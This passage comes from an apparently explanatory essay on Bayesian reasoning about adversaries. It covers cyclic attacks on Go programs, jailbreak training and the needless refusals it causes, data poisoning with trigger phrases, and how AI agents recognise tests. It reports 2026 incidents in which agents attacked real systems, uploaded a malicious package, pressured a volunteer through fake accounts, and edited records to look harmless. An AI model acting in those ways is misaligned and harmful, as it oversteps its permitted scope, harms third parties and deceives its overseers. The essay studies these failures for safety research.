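| Nine rounds | Last one from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | New cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games once the program had 4,096 visits. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it was attacking.

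KataGo learned to beat each known cyclic attack by training on it, which a Bayesian with a prior weight of zero on such attacks could never have done. Tseng and colleagues found that this took little compute compared with finding a new attack. A learner that halves the weight of its remaining hypotheses with every error soon stops making errors, but KataGo seems to learn about one shape of ring at a time, and its developer points out that the number of possible variations is enormous.

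The non-cyclic attack exploits a different gap, which involves the rule against repeating an earlier position. This rule makes no difference in the vast majority of positions. KataGo's developer found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions, even in positions where the rule decides the game. Ordinary games had given the network almost no evidence about whether the rule mattered in those positions, just as a learner that sees only ones as inputs can't tell "copy the input" from "always one".

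These programs had also stopped learning before the final attacks began. The adversary trained against a frozen copy, so it could repeat a winning trick for ever. The error bounds in earlier sections assume a learner that updates after every mistake. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while adversaries are still searching for a weakness, which would make it more like the learner those bounds assume.

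In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the older type of network with a transformer. On 24 games from the original adversary, this lowered the attack's chance of success from about 70% to 24%. But that attack was already known, and in Tseng and colleagues' experiments known attacks were easier to stop than new ones. KataGo released its first official transformer networks in July 2026 and began moving its self-play to them in August. The announcements describe the networks as stronger and more efficient, but give no results against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to a cyclic attack, so the new design alone may not be enough to prevent them.

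Training against a wider range of opponents helps somewhat. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained for a two-player game, some alone and others against a growing collection of opponents. After training, each agent faced a new opponent that learned to exploit it. Agents trained against more varied opponents were generally harder to exploit, but every agent eventually lost to its new opponent more than half the time.

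### Learning while the opponent learns

When an agent keeps training alongside its opponent, the opponent's past behaviour becomes a poor guide to its future behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, improves its performance on past data and assumes that the environment stays the same. A Bayesian can predict a changing opponent if its hypotheses include the way the opponent learns, but this is the grain of truth condition, which has proved hard to guarantee.

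Training both sides together can still produce a safer agent. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single language model write attacks on itself and respond to them. They prove that if the attacker and defender roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the model's response to every prompt is safe according to the system that scores it. The proof assumes a plain refusal always scores zero. If some prompt led to a response with a negative score, the attacker would use that prompt and the defender would do better to refuse, so no response can score below zero at equilibrium.

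In tests on five models, this training reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95%. It also produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender, where the attacker settled into a few patterns. But the proof applies only to a model that has reached equilibrium, and the Go programs show that an agent can still be far from equilibrium after many rounds of training. A mistake in the scoring system would also make the definition of "safe" wrong.

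Another approach uses an adversary to choose the agent's surroundings. Suppose a mouse in a simulated maze earns a reward for reaching some cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns the full reward in 99.9% of mazes, so ordinary training, which optimizes for average reward, does little to correct it. If the cheese is usually elsewhere when people use the agent, the mouse will still run skilfully to the corner, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization.

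*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training an agent to minimise its worst-case regret. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns in a maze than the best possible agent would. The adversary picks mazes where regret is high, so it soon moves the cheese away from the corner. An adversary that only minimised the agent's reward might instead choose mazes where regret is zero because no agent could reach the cheese.

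The guarantee is easy to prove if the agent can see the whole maze. An ideal agent would then have no regret in any maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is at most ε falls short of the ideal by at most ε in every maze, and therefore on any mixture of mazes it might later face. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for a high average reward doesn't guarantee this if mazes with the cheese outside the corner are rare enough. A Bayesian learner can't distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner" using mazes with the cheese in the corner, so the adversary helps it by seeking out mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

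In experiments on three maze tasks, training on randomly drawn mazes failed unless about 10% of the mazes were revealing in two tasks, or 1% in the third. Training on high-regret mazes usually worked with fewer revealing mazes. The best version, which had access to the highest possible reward in each maze, succeeded even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing, the lowest nonzero share tested.

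In practice, nobody knows the highest possible reward, so the adversary has to estimate it. One common method uses the agent's best result so far. This fails in mazes where the agent has never done well, because the estimated regret is then low. In the hardest of the three tasks, training against an adversary that relied on such estimates worked less well than training on random mazes.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found the same weakness in the usual estimates. Their alternative looks for points where the agent's prospects worsened, which suggests that it made a mistake. They also build each maze piece by piece as the agent explores it, so that the adversary can learn which pieces caused trouble. Together, the two changes outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger mazes. But the new estimate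 can treat an impossible maze as a hard one, so they score any maze the agent has never solved as zero. This must also exclude some solvable mazes that are still too hard for the agent.

All these methods need a reliable reward in the unusual cases and a way to produce those cases in training. For example, an adversary that can only choose among mazes with the cheese in the corner can't teach the agent anything about cheese elsewhere.

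### Seeing attacks everywhere

If training is full of attacks, an agent may expect them from ordinary users too. Suppose 90% of the role-playing requests in a model's training data are harmful, but only 1% of those from real users are. A Bayesian agent that takes its prior from training would be right to distrust these requests during training, but it would be unfair to most of the real users who make them.

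Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured this drawback in two small language models. They collected "jailbreaks", prompts that use techniques such as role play to obtain harmful answers, and trained each model on safe responses to the jailbreaks that had worked on it most often. The table shows the results for the larger model (8 billion parameters). The middle column gives the range over two sets of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

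| Additional training | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32% |
| Equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14% |

Every jailbreak in the training data was harmful, so "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak" fitted the data equally well. The harmless lookalikes provided evidence against the second rule. After training on them, the model made considerably fewer needless refusals, though still more than it did originally, and some attacks succeeded again. A control model given the same amount of training on plain harmless prompts became only slightly more likely to refuse, so the attacks caused most of the increase in refusals.

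Other methods lead to fewer needless refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that one earlier safety method made models refuse harmless requests at double-digit rates, while its own method caused almost no such refusals. In *AdvChain* (2025), reasoning models that had practised recovering from flawed reasoning refused fewer harmless prompts than conventionally trained ones. To discourage needless refusals, Liu and colleagues also have the attacker in their game disguise harmless requests, and the defender loses points for refusing them.

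Needless refusals therefore seem to come more from a lack of harmless examples in the training data than from adversarial training itself. Planning for the worst case, however, is deliberately cautious. For example, the infra-Bayesian learner of Aryal and colleagues kept avoiding the better slot machine even when nearly all worlds were safe.

### A few poisoned documents

An adversary may also control a small part of the training data. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, where almost anyone can publish. One might expect the clean text to outweigh a few malicious documents, and to do so more reliably in a larger collection.

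In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adding about 250 poisoned documents to the training text was enough to make a model produce nonsense whenever it met a certain phrase. This held at every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the smaller sets of examples used to adjust a finished model.

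The attack needed 250 poisoned documents for the smallest model. If its success depended on the share of poisoned text, it would have needed more than 5,000 for the largest, but it needed fewer. A Bayesian calculation suggests why. One hypothesis is that text is always ordinary, and another is that it is ordinary except after the phrase. A clean document that doesn't contain the phrase has the same probability under both, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and even a billion such documents don't change the odds.

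Only the poisoned documents change the odds. If each one doubles the odds on the second hypothesis, 250 of them multiply those odds by 2^250. This offsets a prior penalty of up to 250 bits on the exception, however much clean text there is. Dilution would work if many clean documents contained the phrase followed by ordinary text, because each would be evidence against the exception.

This explanation fits the result, but the experiment doesn't prove that the networks reasoned this way. Unlike an exact Bayesian, a network can forget rare examples as it trains on other text. The largest model was also much smaller than many in use today. Producing nonsense is simple to learn, and more complicated behaviour might need more examples. Still, developers can't assume that a larger training set will make a fixed number of poisoned documents harmless.

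## What follows for AI agents whose testers control what they see?

Developers usually test an AI agent before they release it, to learn how it would behave if its actions affected real people. They build the test environment, with invented companies, made-up files and sometimes an imitation of the internet, so they decide everything the agent sees. How much they can learn depends partly on whether the agent can tell it is being tested.

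### Two sides of a perfect test

Suppose a test looks exactly like real use. An agent can respond only to what it sees, so it must behave the same way in both, apart from chance, which is what the tester wants. But nothing the agent sees can then help it tell the two apart, so an agent that starts out 99% sure that it is in a test will still be 99% sure after years of real use.

If the test only resembles real use, the probability of misbehaviour can differ between test and real use by at most the total variation distance between them. Suppose that distance is 0.05 and the agent behaves well in all of 300 tests. The tester can then be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of tests, and therefore in fewer than 6% of real cases.

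The agent's skill at recognising tests puts a lower limit on this distance. If an agent can tell tests from real use 80% of the time when the two are equally common, the distance is at least 0.6 by the earlier formula for telling two sources apart. Even perfect test results would then be compatible with misbehaviour in 60% of real cases. An agent that recognises tests may still behave the same way in tests and in real use, but test results alone can't establish that.

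Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models tell tests from real use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real case. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. If the distance between tests and real use is d, the highest possible score is 1 − (1 − d)²/2, so a score of 0.83 requires a distance of at least about 0.41. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, perhaps because small clues add up over a long task.

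### The odds on "real"

Bayes' rule separates what the agent brings to a situation from what it finds there:

odds on "real" = prior odds from training × likelihood ratio of the surroundings × likelihood ratio of what people tell it

Suppose 99% of an agent's training took place in simulations, so its prior odds of being in real use are 1 to 99. It then finds three independent clues, such as a valid security certificate, each ten times as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds rise to about 10 to 1. If its instructions also state that it is in a simulation, and such a statement is 100 times as probable in a simulation as in real use, the odds fall to about 1 to 10. The agent then needs two more such clues to return to 10 to 1.

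The agent may also consider a replica so good that it would contain every clue, so clues cannot count against it. If this replica and "real" each have a prior weight of 1%, no number of clues can raise the odds on "real" above 1 to 1. Once the instructions say that the surroundings are simulated, that limit falls to 1 to 100.

### Beliefs planted in training

Developers can also change the prior. In synthetic document finetuning, they have a language model write many documents that treat a false claim as true, then train another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how deep the resulting beliefs go. They checked whether a model used the claim in reasoning several steps removed from it, whether it stood by the claim when challenged or told to examine its own beliefs, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled that for facts it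 had learned normally.

Training on invented documents often produced a deep belief by these standards, but not when the claim contradicted basic knowledge about the world. The model abandoned such claims more easily when challenged, and its internal representations of them were different. Stating the claim in a prompt did not produce a deep belief, and neither did directly editing the part of the network that stores a fact.

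A Bayesian would show much the same pattern. If the invented documents are the only ones on some obscure subject, nothing in the rest of the training text counts against them. A false claim about basic physics conflicts with much else the model has read, and the model can draw on that when challenged. A planted belief therefore seems easiest to undo when the model already has plenty of evidence against it. A false belief about the model's own situation, such as who reads its messages, may be harder to undo, because the model has few independent ways to check it.

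### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents that it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

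In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and all were probably scanners that security companies use to inspect new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation, and it treated the scanners as scripted characters.

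In the second case, an unreleased research model's target shut down partway through the exercise. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into a stranger's system, and stopped only when it recognised the name of a real company.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in four runs of one exercise. It found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and attacked it anyway, downloading user data and deleting an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It then broke into a third party's machine, and tried to give up seven more times along the way.

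Another incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Here the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a volunteer's software project and created fake accounts to press the volunteer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

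### Mistaken belief or indifference?

Anthropic at first thought its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. UK AISI was more doubtful about its own incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI's researchers as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". A model that attacks because of a mistaken belief should stop when it learns the targets are real, while one that is indifferent to whether they are real should carry on. Both organisations tested this by editing records of the incidents and having the models continue from them with simulated results.

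The answer differs from model to model. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference, because the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, mostly cases of only reading pages, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic found that the model generally believed it had permission but had hardly ever checked. When asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

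The research model's behavior also depended on what it believed. In replays from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped again only 5.5% of the time, but it stopped every time when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real. It was also willing to abandon the task if the instructions offered a way out.

For Mythos 5, mistaken belief is a weaker explanation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% or so of them. Part of this gap is reasonable, since the fresh copies had not been told that there was no internet access. But if a hundred independent results each favour "real" by a factor of only 1.1, together they favour it by about 14,000 to 1, enough to outweigh a very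 strong prior against it.

A Bayesian could resist even that by giving enough weight to the possibility of a perfect replica. It would then have no reason to become surer of the replica over time, but Mythos 5 did become surer. Soon after deciding to upload the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to questions about them. About 180 steps later, it did so in around 15%.

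Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same drift in simulated replays of the UK AISI incident. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the volunteer was simulated, even though the evidence mostly pointed the other way. Another model judged what Mythos 5 had seen in those 25 replays. It found that the evidence counted against any link between the volunteer and the exercise in 18 replays, favoured neither side in six, and supported a link in only one.

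Its arguments also contained errors that calculating a likelihood ratio would expose. In 90% of its answers about whether the volunteer was real, it mentioned a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took as a sign that the volunteer was an AI agent, but many human programmers keep such a file. In 21% of its answers, it noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise. It had found the project by searching for words from that theme, and it did not account for this. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the volunteer was simulated.

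The strongest evidence for indifference is that correcting the belief did not stop the attack. Long tasks exceed what a model can process at once, so it works from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, including that the volunteer was a real person and not part of the exercise. With about four of them, Mythos 5 more often than not responded, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. A separate section with an explicit order not to attack stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays.

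Anthropic found something similar when it added realistic details just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. One plain line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do so.

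A plain statement worked in one experiment, but 16 clarifications failed in the other. The position of the statement may explain some of the difference. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns followed the reminder. The clarifications were in a long summary mostly about how to continue the attack.

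Even if Mythos 5 sincerely but wrongly believed that its target was not real, that belief would not excuse the attack. At one point Anthropic asked it for the probability that the target was real, and it answered 5%. At that probability, an attack is worthwhile only if success is worth more than a twentieth of the harm it would do to a real victim, and solving a practice exercise is worth very little. When asked why it was going ahead, the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

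Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that when someone challenged Mythos 5 during the UK AISI incident, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A model that thought it was playing against a scripted character could have done the same, so the edits don't prove that Mythos 5 knew it was dealing with a real person.

Both organisations prefer an explanation between the two, which they call biased or motivated reasoning. On this view, the model is inclined to finish its task and tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured this habit, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic had access and found no single cause. Milder cases of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes and did not become more common during training. Anthropic did find that many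 training environments are simulations, so a model may have learned to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

Anthropic also found that training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible seem to reduce biased reasoning. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on such exercises but released a version without them because employees found that version more usable, a decision it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, more training of this kind lowered the average score for biased reasoning to about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

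### When models recognise a test

Newer models did better in similar tests, but they were also better at recognising that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated exercises in which an attack on an outsider was tempting but out of scope. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, how often it stated in its reasoning that the results it saw were fabricated, and the main reason it gave for holding back.

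| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
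| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | practical obstacles |

Such figures may overstate the danger if a model attacks because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt. They may also understate it, since a model that suspects a test of its conduct may hold back. The first problem affects GPT-6 Astra most. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, but might act differently on the real internet because it usually stated that the results were fabricated.

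The second problem affects the newer Claude models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, but when asked about the purpose of the exercise, it identified one 45% of the time. The later Claude models raised the possibility much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of their lower attack rates comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is not entirely reassuring either, because the model mostly cited practical obstacles and might attack if attacking were easier.

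Anthropic's simulated exercises gave much higher figures for two of the same models. Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic counted more kinds of action in these exercises, such as faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The ranking of Mythos 5 as the worst of the models is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

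In UK AISI's tests, models rarely refused to help with safety research, but UK AISI says it can't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

A model's claim to be in a simulation is also weak evidence that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real. The incidents support this advice, because a model that does harm whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if it can believe this while on the real internet.

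### What deceiving a model costs

Testers who want a realistic test have a reason to tell the agent that the situation is real. Each false claim makes the same statement weaker evidence when it is true. Suppose operators always say "this is real" in real use, and the agent's other evidence leaves the odds on "real" at 1 to 99. If the agent knows roughly how often testers also say it, the statement's effect depends on that frequency.

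| Share of tests that falsely say "this is real" | Likelihood ratio of the statement | Odds on "real" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 10 to 1 |
| 1% | 100 | about 1 to 1 |
| 10% | 10 | about 1 to 10 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 to 99 |

If the agent is told in every test that the situation is real, an operator's true warning during a real emergency gives it no evidence that it isn't being tested. Realistic surroundings also become weaker evidence as testers get better at imitating them, so a genuine certificate or a real person's messages should persuade the agent less.

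The incident experiments did not vary how often anyone had lied to a model, so they don't measure this effect directly, but they do show how much damage a single false statement can do. In Anthropic's four incidents nobody meant to deceive the models, but the instructions said there was no internet access, and two of the models explained away real signs of the internet as parts of an elaborate fake. Planting beliefs may also create another problem. Researchers publish such experiments, and a later model that reads about them has some reason to doubt what its training taught it about its situation.

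Developers could limit the harm by reserving one form of statement that they never use falsely. If they sent it in every real case, a model could recognise a test by its absence. They could instead send it in only the 1% of real cases where it mattered most. Its presence would then prove that the surroundings were real, while its absence would multiply the odds that a case was real by 0.99, so tests would remain almost as realistic as before. The model would still need a way to check that the statement came from its developers, since anyone who learned the wording could copy it.
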